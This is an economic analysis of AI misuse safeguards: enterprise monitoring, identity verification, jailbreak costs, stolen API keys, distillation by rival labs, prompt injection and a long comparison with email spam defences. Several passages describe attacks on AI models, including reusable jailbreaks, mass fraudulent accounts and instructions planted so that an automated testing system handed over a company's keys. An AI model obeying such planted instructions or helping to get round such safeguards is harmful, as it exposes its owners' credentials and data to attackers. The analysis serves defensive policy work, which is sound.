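In September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the text.

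Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits more than 100 organisations with helping to design the safeguards, including a group to which the security chiefs of the largest US banks belong. Many of these companies must follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and their own reviewers are already cleared to see them.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider to store, read, write and transfer the data. Labor is probably the larger cost. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue.

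Suppose a bank sends a million exchanges a day, each 80 kilobytes long. Thirty days of records take up 2,400 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte for storage and nine cents for transferring each gigabyte once, the cloud bill is $264 a month. If the system flags one exchange in 100,000, the bank has ten alerts a day. At half an hour each and $60 an hour, reviewing them costs $9,000 a month, about 34 times as much as the cloud. (The prices and rates are invented, but staff would still cost more if the monitor read everything ten times.)

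The customer also loses some features, which its engineers have to work around. Under the arrangement, Anthropic's service for large batches of requests doesn't accept new jobs, and its hosted agents don't run. A customer that uses its own encryption key with Fable or Mythos can't use structured outputs, which put answers in a fixed format that other software can read.

Leaving the review to the customer makes sense when a thief has stolen an employee's password, since colleagues can ask the employee about the activity. It works badly when the company is the attacker, because the warning goes to the attackers. According to *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic confirms each organisation's eligibility before granting access, which should make malicious customers rarer.

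OpenAI had previewed a rival system two weeks before, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's June rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks on data that the customer either stores itself or encrypts with its own keys. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. To contest a mistaken alert, the customer may have to disclose some of the text it was trying to keep private.

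Smaller customers have less choice. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, Anthropic's June retention rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use Mythos-class models. A large company can keep its data private by spending money on staff and cloud storage, while a two-person firm has to let Anthropic hold its data or use a weaker model.

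### Verification as screening

In economics, "screening" means setting a condition that leads people to reveal something about themselves by accepting or declining it. For example, an insurer that offers a cheaper policy with a high excess attracts people who expect few accidents. Identity verification works the same way if honest users think it is worth applying and attackers don't.

Let V be the value of the exemption compared with the applicant's next best option, and p the chance of approval. A is the cost of applying and meeting the conditions, and L is the expected loss from being caught in a lie. Applying is worthwhile if

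pV > A + L.

For an honest applicant, L is close to zero. An attacker has to forge documents, which raises A, and risks exposure, which raises L. The screen also depends on attackers having a low chance of approval, because an attacker who expects to steal millions may be willing to pay a hundred times what an honest applicant pays.

A large bank passes the identity checks easily. In the earlier example, a security analyst with five false refusals a day lost $13,500 a year. If an exemption removes 90% of those refusals for 50 analysts, it saves the bank about $607,000 a year. The application might take 100 hours of staff time, or $6,000, since regulators already require much of the evidence. Including the full cost of storing and reviewing its data, the bank gains about five times what it spends.

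**A freelance security tester** would save about $12,000 a year at the same rate, so an afternoon of paperwork is worthwhile. The problem is p, because breaking into a client's systems requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't have. As an individual, the tester can get Defense Access for independent research, such as finding flaws for a public reward.

Setting up a company may not help a skilled tester who works alone. A small testing firm needs a registration at least a year old and two testers with certifications, unless it has stronger proof in its own name, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. It then needs the separate approval for client work. A lone tester can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to honesty, however carefully they fill in the form.

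A student has less to gain from an exemption. Suppose a computer security course leads to 20 false refusals, each costing $3 in time, so the exemption is worth at most $60. If a security key and two hours of form-filling also cost $60, and the chance of approval is one half, applying isn't worthwhile. An honest student would then not apply, which is the behavior expected of an attacker. A university could solve this by applying on its students' behalf, since Anthropic accepts universities and OpenAI's biology terms allow supervised scientific education.

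An attacker who steals a business account that already has an exemption can use the exemption without applying for one, and any penalty falls first on the company. Verification also makes such an account more attractive to steal. Identity checks at the application stage can't prevent this, so the programmes need conditions that protect the account after approval.

Anthropic currently requires Defense Access API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, to expire within seven days. A key stolen at a random moment has three and a half days left on average. From 15 December, Anthropic won't allow API keys on this tier. Someone who steals an account without an exemption has to apply for one as its administrator, show identification and wait, which gives the owner time to notice. If the account is already exempt, the main defence left is monitoring for unusual behaviour. Anthropic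 cites stolen business credentials as one of its reasons for storing data.

### The applicants left out

The engineer at ./techtipsy objects that criminals don't need approval, because they can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This is a good objection where those models do the job equally well, since verification then burdens only honest people. It is weaker for work that only the newest closed models can do.

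Another objection is that the programmes shut out small and foreign applicants. A European grid operator that wants Specialized Access has to go through a review involving the US government. After export controls on Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announced restored access for a set of US organisations. Nationality isn't always a barrier, though, and size seems to be the more consistent obstacle. Project Glasswing expanded to more than 15 countries, and OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in June (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*).

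The usual defense of identity checks is that a provider that can't tell people apart has to refuse everyone or admit everyone, which are both worse than checking. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* makes a version of this argument. It concedes that the checks won't stop all misuse but says they let OpenAI offer riskier capabilities to more defenders.

Exempting some users can save a lot of money compared with refusing everyone. The 500 security analysts in the earlier example together lose $6.75 million a year. Suppose 400 of them get an exemption that costs $300 each and removes 90% of their refusals. The total cost falls to about $2 million, but the other 100 analysts still lose $13,500 each, which is about two thirds of that total.

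This is a good argument for having exemptions, but it doesn't justify every rule about who gets one. OpenAI could explain its rejections, and Anthropic could accept a lone tester with strong references. Both changes would take more staff time, and large customers are cheaper to review per person, regardless of how trustworthy they are. If a review costs the lab $300, approving a bank's team of 75 costs $4 a person, while approving 75 freelancers separately costs $300 each.

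Exemptions may also weaken the pressure on labs to improve their filters. A bank that keeps getting false refusals can threaten to leave, and the lab will take the threat seriously. Once the bank is exempt, the complaints come mostly from freelancers, students and small firms, whose departure would cost the lab much less.

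## What defences cost attackers

A filter that blocks legitimate penetration testers is easier to justify if it hinders criminals much more. Whether it does depends on the criminals' resources, what they stand to gain and what alternatives they have.

Defences can take up an attacker's time and money and worsen the answers they get. Finding a jailbreak takes time and skill. Tokens and accounts cost money, and some providers also charge for blocked requests. The lab may ban an account that the attacker bought or spent weeks building up. While the attacker is still rewording prompts, someone may fix the software flaw or notice the operation. Even when an attack succeeds, the answer may be worse than an unguarded model would have given.

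### When an attack stops paying

Suppose a full answer is worth G to the attacker, who has a chance s of getting one past the safeguards. Let q be the share of the value that survives if the answer is incomplete, and K the total cost in time, fees, delay and lost accounts. U is the net gain from the attacker's best alternative, such as another model, or zero if the alternative is to give up. The attacker carries on only while

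sqG − K > U.

A defence can lower s or q, or raise K. The attacker then gives up if U is zero, but switches to the alternative if U is high, which may leave the victim no safer than before.

In an invented example, a fraudster has a model write a million personalised scam messages. Each message brings in one cent on average and costs 0.4 cents to generate, so the profit is $6,000. If the fraudster also pays for blocked requests and retries until all million messages are written, the profit falls to zero when the filter blocks 60% of requests. If an open-weight model can write messages that bring in 0.8 cents and cost 0.3 cents each, the fraudster can earn $5,000 by using it instead, and will switch once the filter blocks more than 20%. The defence then costs the fraudster $1,000 per million messages, and this loss stays the same even if the filter blocks 99%, because the fraudster no longer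 uses the filtered model.

Attackers with thin margins are the most sensitive to cost. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, argues that AI has cut the labour an attack needs and left the potential payoff largely unchanged. Targets that were once not worth the effort are now worth attacking. A defence that restores some of the attacker's costs would protect those targets first.

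A hobbyist who wants a forbidden answer for fun has little to gain. If the answer is worth $30 to them and they value their time at $10 an hour, they give up after three hours. But many enjoy the puzzle and hardly mind the time. The risk of losing the account they use every day may deter them more than the time spent.

The calculation is very different for a well-funded group that needs only one success. One Russian-speaking criminal operation, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020, sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim. A $14,000 jailbreak would pay for itself if it raised such a group's chance of collecting $1.5 million by about one percentage point. A group that wants to kill people may not weigh costs against income, so a defence has to make its attack fail or delay it until somebody catches the group.

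### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below $14,000. It did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred, which would put the cheapest model to jailbreak at about $140 or less. The $14,000 is a minimum for FAR.AI's own attacks, and an attacker with a better method might spend less.

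Britain's AI Security Institute measures the effort of jailbreaking a model by how much time experts need to do it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

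Those tests covered models released up to October 2025. In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied for the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Even at $300 an hour, that is $1,800 of labour. Few people have the testers' skills, and a beginner would take far longer or fail.

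The effort also varies widely within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, the speaker says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Between providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The speaker attributes improvements in defences mainly to effort and investment, and much less to the models becoming more capable. Attacks take longer where labs chose to invest in defences, but an attacker who can use any provider's model can pick the one that takes the least time to jailbreak.

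Rewards for finding flaws are another rough measure of attackers' costs. Anthropic's red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 1,700 hours. At $60 an hour, that is roughly $100,000 of work, well above the top reward of $35,000. A reward also raises U for anyone who would rather sell a jailbreak to the lab than use it. But people can do both. One criminal in Anthropic's misuse report claimed to have collected ordinary bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the criminal had broken into and extorted.

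How much a poorer answer hinders an attacker depends on what they already know. An answer with 40% of the detail an unguarded model would give may be useless to a novice, who can't tell which steps are missing. It could be nearly as useful as the full answer to an expert who needed help with only one step.

### One jailbreak, many users

Attackers can copy a jailbreak in seconds, even if it took days to find. If a thousand people use a jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find, that works out to $14 each. A hobbyist who would have given up after three hours of searching can then succeed in a few minutes.

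Other attacks are reusable too. After GTG-50020 found a way into one AI company, a campaign run from the same infrastructure used similar methods against about thirty others in roughly four days, with slight changes for each. The attackers wanted to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to reach it failed.

The defender's costs don't shrink with repetition. A filter has to check every request, including those from people who don't know the jailbreak exists. In the earlier example, false refusals cost a lab's users $54,000 a day, or nearly $20 million a year, while the attacker pays only once to discover the jailbreak.

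A lab has a big advantage because it runs the model on its own servers and can change its safeguards for everyone at once. Makers of ordinary software have to wait for customers to install security updates. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute's six-hour jailbreak. This shows that a lab can respond quickly, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

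Quick repairs make jailbreaks worth less. Suppose a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and brings its owner $1,000 a day. It has to last two weeks to break even, so if the lab finds and fixes it after one week, the owner loses $7,000. For this attacker, halving the life of a jailbreak changes the ratio of gain to cost as much as doubling the price of finding it. The owner also has a reason to keep it secret, because the more people use it, the sooner the lab is likely to notice. This limits how widely the most valuable jailbreaks spread. Quick repairs give no protection against a group that needs only one answer.

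### Moving to a model without safeguards

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its guardrails, and the developer can't ban them or update their copy. An attacker blocked by a closed model's filters can switch to such a model, so even strict filters deprive them of at most the difference in capability between the closed model and the best one they can download.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured this difference in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a capability index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. By this measure, an attacker who can wait about three months can get the same general capability from a model that no lab monitors.

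The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It has grown daily since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Other estimates are longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. If the private tests are the better guide, safeguards on closed models can hinder attackers more than Raschka's figure suggests.

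A general index may also be a poor measure of the particular skill an attacker needs. The open-weight GLM 5.3 was already a good enough substitute for one such job. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, summarizing an October study, reports that it turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000, before users had received the update.

Three months can still be valuable to defenders, because a software company with access to the stronger model can look for its own flaws before criminals have an equally good tool. But the Firefox result suggests that the company also has to get its fixes onto users' machines, because attackers can use a published fix to work out where to look.

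Anthropic's misuse report describes many criminals who used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus despite close open-weight alternatives, though Anthropic can't see the attackers who chose an open-weight model. Apart from one case of model copying, none of the reported misuse involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos. Anthropic points to the stronger safeguards on those two models, and attackers may have chosen its less protected models instead. But Fable had been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and Mythos was open to very few customers, so their absence is only weak evidence that the safeguards deterred attackers.

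### Working on someone else's account

Stolen access may be another reason criminals keep using closed models. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen API key, use computing power that the owner pays for, and hide behind the owner's name. One French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys. In another case, a criminal used one company's key for about three weeks to attack others.

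With a stolen key, the fraudster in the earlier example pays nothing for tokens. They now make $10,000 per million messages, twice the profit from using the open-weight model. A blocked request only delays them, since they can resend it at the key owner's expense. A filter that blocked 20% of requests would have driven them away when they were paying for tokens, but even one that blocked 90% might not now. The owner also faces any violation fees and bans.

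The fraudster still has to obtain keys, and each one stops working when the owner or the lab notices. Criminals have set up a market that divides this work. Some groups only steal access, which they sell through brokers to unauthorised resellers, who use up one key after another. Buyers can also be victims. One group offered discounted access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their real Anthropic credentials.

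Identity checks make it harder to open a false account, but criminals can get around them. GTG-50020 passed automated checks at online exchanges and marketplaces and took over sessions in which its victims had just verified their identities.

### Copying a model through false accounts

The largest known use of fraudulent accounts is for distillation, training one model on another's answers. Distillation is a normal way for a lab to make a smaller version of its own model, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude and doesn't sell access in China. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account collected fewer than 700 exchanges on average, so losing one would hardly have mattered.

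Attempts to distil Claude grew, and Anthropic's accusations in September included a single campaign of 151 million exchanges that it attributed to Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The distillers got access partly through stolen credit cards and API keys. They also adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

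In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that distillers were harvesting around 90% to 99% less of the model's written reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the reduction as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens extracted.

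If the distillers kept spending as much as before, each token of reasoning now costs them 10 to 100 times more. If they cut their spending and moved to another company's model, that figure partly reflects the move instead of a higher cost per token. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so a distiller who found a method that is harder to detect would make the defences look more effective than they are.

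A report on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn gives more detail. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the defences have three parts:

- New restrictions limit access to the reasoning. For example, API accounts created after 31 August can't edit the earlier context of a conversation.
- A two-stage classifier, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, blocks attempts to extract the reasoning.
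- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits and pay for blocked requests.

Anthropic has disclosed that it charges for blocked requests only where the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming tasks, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Providing only summaries therefore lowers q in the deterrence condition, but the distiller still gets a model that programs well. The two scores don't show how much the summaries helped, because that depends on how well the model would have scored without them.

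Some honest developers had to change their software to fit the new restrictions, and the classifier sometimes blocks their requests. Anthropic loses revenue, because distillers pay for what they use unless they have stolen the access. According to 许, Anthropic refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic and gave up "meaningful" revenue. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $5 million. Anthropic warns that distillers can move to less protected models if other providers don't adopt similar defences.

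These defences may also affect what jailbreakers and fraudsters can do. Moonshot makes Kimi, and Anthropic says that Zhipu, which makes GLM, distilled the cybersecurity capabilities of leading US models. If distillation is an important reason open-weight models are only about three months behind closed ones, making it harder should widen the gap. Criminals who switch to open-weight models would then give up more capability. It is too early to see this in the figures, and Chinese labs have other ways to improve their models.

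### Attacks that involve no account

Prompt injection doesn't require an account with the lab, so fees and bans don't deter it. Someone who hides instructions in a web page only has to write the text and put it online.

Suppose an attacker spends $100 placing the same hidden instruction on many pages, and 50,000 assistants read it. A filter stops 99.9% of the attempts, so 50 succeed. If each success is worth $20, the attacker takes in $1,000. The filter would have to stop more than 99.99% of the attempts for the attacker to lose money.

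Reducing the attacker's gain may be easier. If the assistant must ask its user before sending money or private data, a successful injection might be worth $1 instead of $20. The same 50 successes would then bring in $50, half of what the attacker spent, without any improvement to the filter.

A single success can be enough when an assistant holds something valuable. GTG-50020 planted instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read, and the system handed over the company's keys for several AI providers. The attacker then switched to those keys, so the company paid for the continued attack on itself and for attacks on others.

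## How the costs of email spam were divided

Spammers, like people who hide instructions in web pages, don't need an account with the company whose filter they are trying to evade. A mailbox provider can't bill or suspend them, so someone else has to pay to block unwanted messages. Engineers and economists have argued since the early 1990s about who should pay.

### Leaving the cost with recipients

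At first, much of the burden fell on recipients, who deleted spam themselves, while spammers paid almost nothing. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) put the cost of mailing a thousand paper advertisements at $250 to $1,000 and the going rate for a thousand spam emails at just under 8 cents. At that price, a spammer can profit even if hardly anyone responds, and has no reason to leave anyone off the list.

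To find out how many people responded, the researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Storm's operators sent orders to these computers through intermediary machines, and the researchers ran eight of the intermediaries. They let the spam go out but changed its links, so anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website. On the copy of an online pharmacy, visitors could fill a basket, but the checkout button produced an error message. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale. Another campaign offered a fake electronic postcard to trick people into installing Storm.

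| Stage | Pharmacy | Fake postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases or installations | 28 | 316 |

About one pharmacy email in 12 million led to a sale, and the 28 sales totaled $2,731.88. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the network, which would put Storm's pharmacy sales at roughly $3.5 million a year if it sent continuously. They warned that 28 sales from one campaign are weak evidence for that figure. Paying someone else to send the emails would have cost more than $25,000, about nine times the revenue, so they suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves.

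Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, used infiltration studies to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. They put the cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion. According to Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), they calculated users' share by multiplying the number of spam messages that got past filters by the cost of dealing with each one. They added the cost of filtering and of mail servers, which needed more than five times as much capacity as they would have without spam.

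On these figures, spammers cost other people about $100 for every dollar they earned. It isn't clear whose costs the $20 billion covers, because a passage from the paper, quoted in the New Statesman, gives the same figure for the whole world. If it covers only Americans, the true ratio is higher than 100, since the revenue figure is worldwide.

An economist who had discussed the paper at a conference wrote on Digitopoly that this cost was a trade-off for having an email system that lets anyone reach anyone. That openness is valuable because a message from a stranger may be a job offer. The proposals to charge senders were meant to preserve it while making bulk mail expensive.

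### Charging senders in computing time

Storm's pharmacy campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email, so even a tiny charge would have wiped out its revenue. But charging one cent for every email would have cost senders $91 billion a year, according to slides by Laurie and Clayton (2004). Much of that would have been a transfer to whoever collected the money, though somebody would still have had to build a worldwide collection system.

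In 1992, the IBM researchers Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that senders spend computing time instead. They argued that email's low cost and the ease of copying a message to many people "all but invite abuse", as quoted in Bitcoin Magazine's *Genesis Files*. Adam Back, who didn't know of their work, proposed a similar scheme called Hashcash in 1997.

*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a stamp that is slow to make and quick to check. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, and keeps changing the number until the hash begins with k zeros. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so a stamp takes 2ᵏ tries on average. With 20 zeros, that is about a million tries, but the recipient's computer can check the stamp by computing one hash. A stamp for one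 address is invalid at another, so a spammer with a million targets has to make a million stamps.

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton calculated how many seconds of computing a stamp should require to deter spammers. They first supposed that spammers buy their own computers. A computer cost about $1 a day to own and run, and a spammer with 100 of them would want to clear another $1 a day from each. Spammers then charged 0.005 cents per email, so a computer had to send 40,000 a day to earn $2, and a stamp that took just over two seconds would have prevented that. But advertisers of high-margin goods could have afforded 0.1 cents, which some spammers had charged in the past. At that price, 2,000 emails bring in $2, so the stamp has to take 43 seconds.

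They then supposed that spammers control a million hijacked computers. Keeping spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email would require limiting each computer to 250 messages a day, or nearly six minutes of work per message. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, apart from mailing lists, so both limits look generous, but many people send far more than the average. Laurie and Clayton checked the limits against a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider.

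| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million |
|---|---|---|
| Emails per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Computing time per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Ordinary sender's limit, as a multiple of the average | 8 | 4 |
| Legitimate customers over the limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |

(The multiple of 8 allows for spammers buying machines four times as fast as some of their victims' machines.)

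The hourly figures were worse, because a hijacked computer can make stamps all night, while its owner may switch it on just before writing an email. Between 5% and 13% of users would have hit a limit. At 346 seconds per stamp, someone who sat down to send 12 emails would have waited over an hour for the last one to be sent.

Hijacking computers also shifts the cost to their owners, who would have paid for the electricity. Spammers could have replaced any machines they lost. Kanich and colleagues later estimated that Storm's malware campaigns could recruit between 3,500 and 8,500 computers a day. At that rate, collecting a million would take four to ten months, assuming none were lost.

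*The economics of spam*, a set of MIT CSAIL lecture notes, suggests that a charge per message might still reduce spam greatly, because spam is profitable only if it is very cheap to send. That is plausible, given how little Storm earned per email. But the best filters of 2004 already held spam to about 6% of the volume of legitimate mail. To match that result against spammers with a million hijacked computers, each stamp would have had to take nearly a minute to compute, and everyone would have needed new software.

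Back objected that senders could limit stamps to people they had never written to before. In a mailing-list reply, *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) accepted that this might change the calculation but said it would add many complications. This exemption would have helped ordinary correspondents most. A shop that emails each new customer a receipt would still have had to make a stamp for each one, much as a spammer would.

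### Asking strangers for a deposit

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed a payment that honest senders could get back. Each recipient sets a price for messages from strangers, who must attach a bond of that amount. After reading the message, the recipient either returns the bond or keeps it. People the recipient already knows don't post a bond.

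They showed that a bond posted by the sender can work better than a filter that never makes mistakes. Suppose an advertisement is worth 10 cents to its sender and wastes 3 cents of the recipient's time. A perfect filter blocks it, so neither gains anything. With a bond of 5 cents, which the recipient keeps, the sender gains 5 cents and the recipient gains 2. The bond also puts the work of sorting messages on the sender, who knows what is in them.

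The trouble is that recipients can profit by asking too much. Let c be the cost of reading a message and r its average value to the recipient. In the simplest version of the model, where recipients keep every bond and all message values within a range are equally likely, the best bond for society is

b = c − r,

which is the average nuisance. The bond that earns the recipient most is

b = ½[(m − k) + (c − r)],

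where m is what the most valuable message is worth to its sender and k is the cost of sending it. If m is 10 cents, k is zero, c is 3 cents and r is 1 cent, society does best with a bond of 2 cents, but the recipient will ask for 6. Messages worth between 2 and 6 cents to their senders then go unsent, although on average each would have done more good than harm.

Loder and colleagues argued that recipients would have reasons to return some bonds, for instance to build a reputation that attracts senders who can't afford to lose the money. According to the blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice*, the scheme would cost billions of dollars to build and be a constant source of fraud. For example, a virus could post bonds with a computer owner's money, and a crook could set up thousands of mailboxes to collect them.

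Some services did charge marketers to send email. In 2006, BU Today interviewed Van Alstyne for *How to kill spam dead in its tracks* about plans by AOL and Yahoo to sell bulk senders direct access to inboxes. He expected the plans to reduce fraudulent email but increase unsolicited advertising, which makes sense because the fee goes to the provider and the recipient gets nothing. By 2008, according to Joseph and Thevaranjan's *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam* (2008), marketers could subscribe to services that charged postage, while bonds were less well known.

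### Providers pay for filters

Mailbox providers could install filters without anyone else's agreement. When Kanich and colleagues had the Storm botnet send its pharmacy spam to test accounts, fewer than one message in 10,000 reached the inbox at Gmail or Yahoo, and none did at Hotmail. Providers and network operators also shared lists of computers that had sent spam. Some Storm computers weren't yet on one such list when the researchers first saw them, and those that were added later were typically added within an hour and a half.

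An email provider can spread the cost of filtering across many users. If it spends $200 million a year on filtering for a billion users (invented figures), that is 20 cents each, which it can recover from advertising or subscriptions without anyone noticing. It also has good reasons to filter, because users abandon mailboxes full of spam and stored spam takes up disk space.

Filtering raised spammers' costs too. If a filter stops 99.9% of spam, the spammer has to send a thousand messages for each one that arrives. At the market price for sending spam, each visit to the Storm pharmacy would have cost about $2.50. *Why email spam is on the decline* (Mitchell, 2013) reports an estimate by the security company Kaspersky that a click from spam cost about $4.45 by 2013, compared with about 10 cents for a click from a Facebook advertisement. Some sellers of fake luxury goods had already moved to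 social networks. Filters had imposed much of the cost that stamps were supposed to impose, without anyone having to collect it. But spammers responded by sending more, and other people's servers had to handle the extra messages.

The provider doesn't bear the loss when it puts a legitimate message in the junk folder. The sender loses a sale or a reply, and the recipient may never know that the message arrived. Businesses that depend on email therefore spend money on "deliverability", the work of keeping their messages out of junk folders.

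### Bulk senders pay to identify themselves

In February 2024, Google and Yahoo made some of this work compulsory for bulk senders. PowerDMARC, which sells email authentication, also names Apple in *Gmail Enforcement 2025*. Google's rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages in a day to personal Gmail accounts. Anyone who does this once is permanently classed as a bulk sender, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

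Bulk senders have to set up three kinds of record. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message. DMARC tells the receiving server what to do with messages that fail these checks. Marketing emails also need a one-click unsubscribe link. Google tells senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, which is 15 complaints a day for someone who sends 5,000 messages a day.

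For nearly two years, when senders broke the rules, Google mostly warned them or delayed their mail. In November 2025 it stepped up enforcement, and non-compliant messages now risk permanent rejection. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) points out that the requirements didn't change, and they were still in Google's FAQ in August 2026. Google can reject a message that fails authentication or send it to the junk folder. Senders lose access to Google's help with delivery problems if they don't offer one-click unsubscribe or if their complaint rate exceeds 0.3%. After exceeding that rate, they have to stay below it for seven days in a row to become eligible again.

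These rules cost senders very little per message. Suppose setting up the records takes ten hours at $60 an hour. For someone who sends 5,000 messages a day, the $600 adds about 0.03 cents per message over the first year, and for a company that sends 5 million a day, it adds a thousandth of that. A spammer can also afford this and can authenticate a domain as easily as an honest business can. The rules help by attaching complaints to the right domain. Loder and colleagues predicted in 2006 that any realistic solution would have to include reliable identity, because a list of trusted senders is useless if a spammer can forge their names.

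A sender's reputation works rather like an attention bond. Recipients can take some of it away by reporting a message as spam, which makes the sender's later messages less likely to be delivered. Recipients get no money for reporting, so they have little reason to report messages they wanted. Google also solved the adoption problem that had held back Hashcash. It didn't have to persuade every sender to change at once, because few businesses can do without reaching Gmail users.

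### How far AI resembles email

Like email providers, AI labs check every message automatically at a low average cost and spread that cost over all their users. Both also face opponents who adapt quickly. Loder and colleagues cite internet providers' reports that spammers got around new filters in as little as two hours. Jailbreakers have an advantage over spammers because they see at once whether the model has answered. A spammer usually learns only that a server accepted the message, which may have gone to a junk folder.

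Harmful traffic makes up a much larger share of email than of AI requests. In June 2004, about 65% of all email was spam. In the earlier base-rate example, where one request in 10,000 was harmful, fewer than 2% of the classifier's blocks hit someone who meant harm. If 65% of requests had been harmful, the figure would have been 99.7%. Penalising everyone a filter blocks would therefore have been fairly accurate for email in 2004, but in AI it would mostly penalise innocent people.

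AI providers, however, can charge for blocked requests, as SpaceXAI and Anthropic do. Their users already have accounts and payment details, so a lab doesn't have to build a payment system or wait for everyone else to adopt one. But attackers can use stolen accounts to shift the charges to other people, much as spammers used hijacked computers to send email at other people's expense.

A lab that keeps the fee for a blocked request earns money from false refusals, just as a recipient who can keep a sender's bond gains by calling a good message spam. Loder and colleagues suggested removing the recipient's incentive by giving seized bonds to a charity or a government. A lab could do the same with its fees, and attackers would still pay as much as before.

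People who are wrongly blocked are easier to identify in AI than in email, at least in principle, because someone whose request Claude refuses usually sees the refusal, while someone whose email lands in a junk folder isn't notified. But some losses are as hidden as lost email, as with the buyer who never got a quote for a gas-detection tube. Google now gives senders whose messages it rejects a code for the requirement they failed, such as a missing SPF record, which they can fix in an afternoon. A toxicologist who learns that a request fell into the "biology" category has no similar fix, because the subject of the work triggered the block.

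The largest difference is the damage that a single miss can do. A filter should block a message when the expected harm of letting it through is greater than the expected loss from blocking it. If p is the probability that the message is harmful, H the harm it would do and F the loss from blocking a harmless message, that means blocking when

p > F / (F + H).

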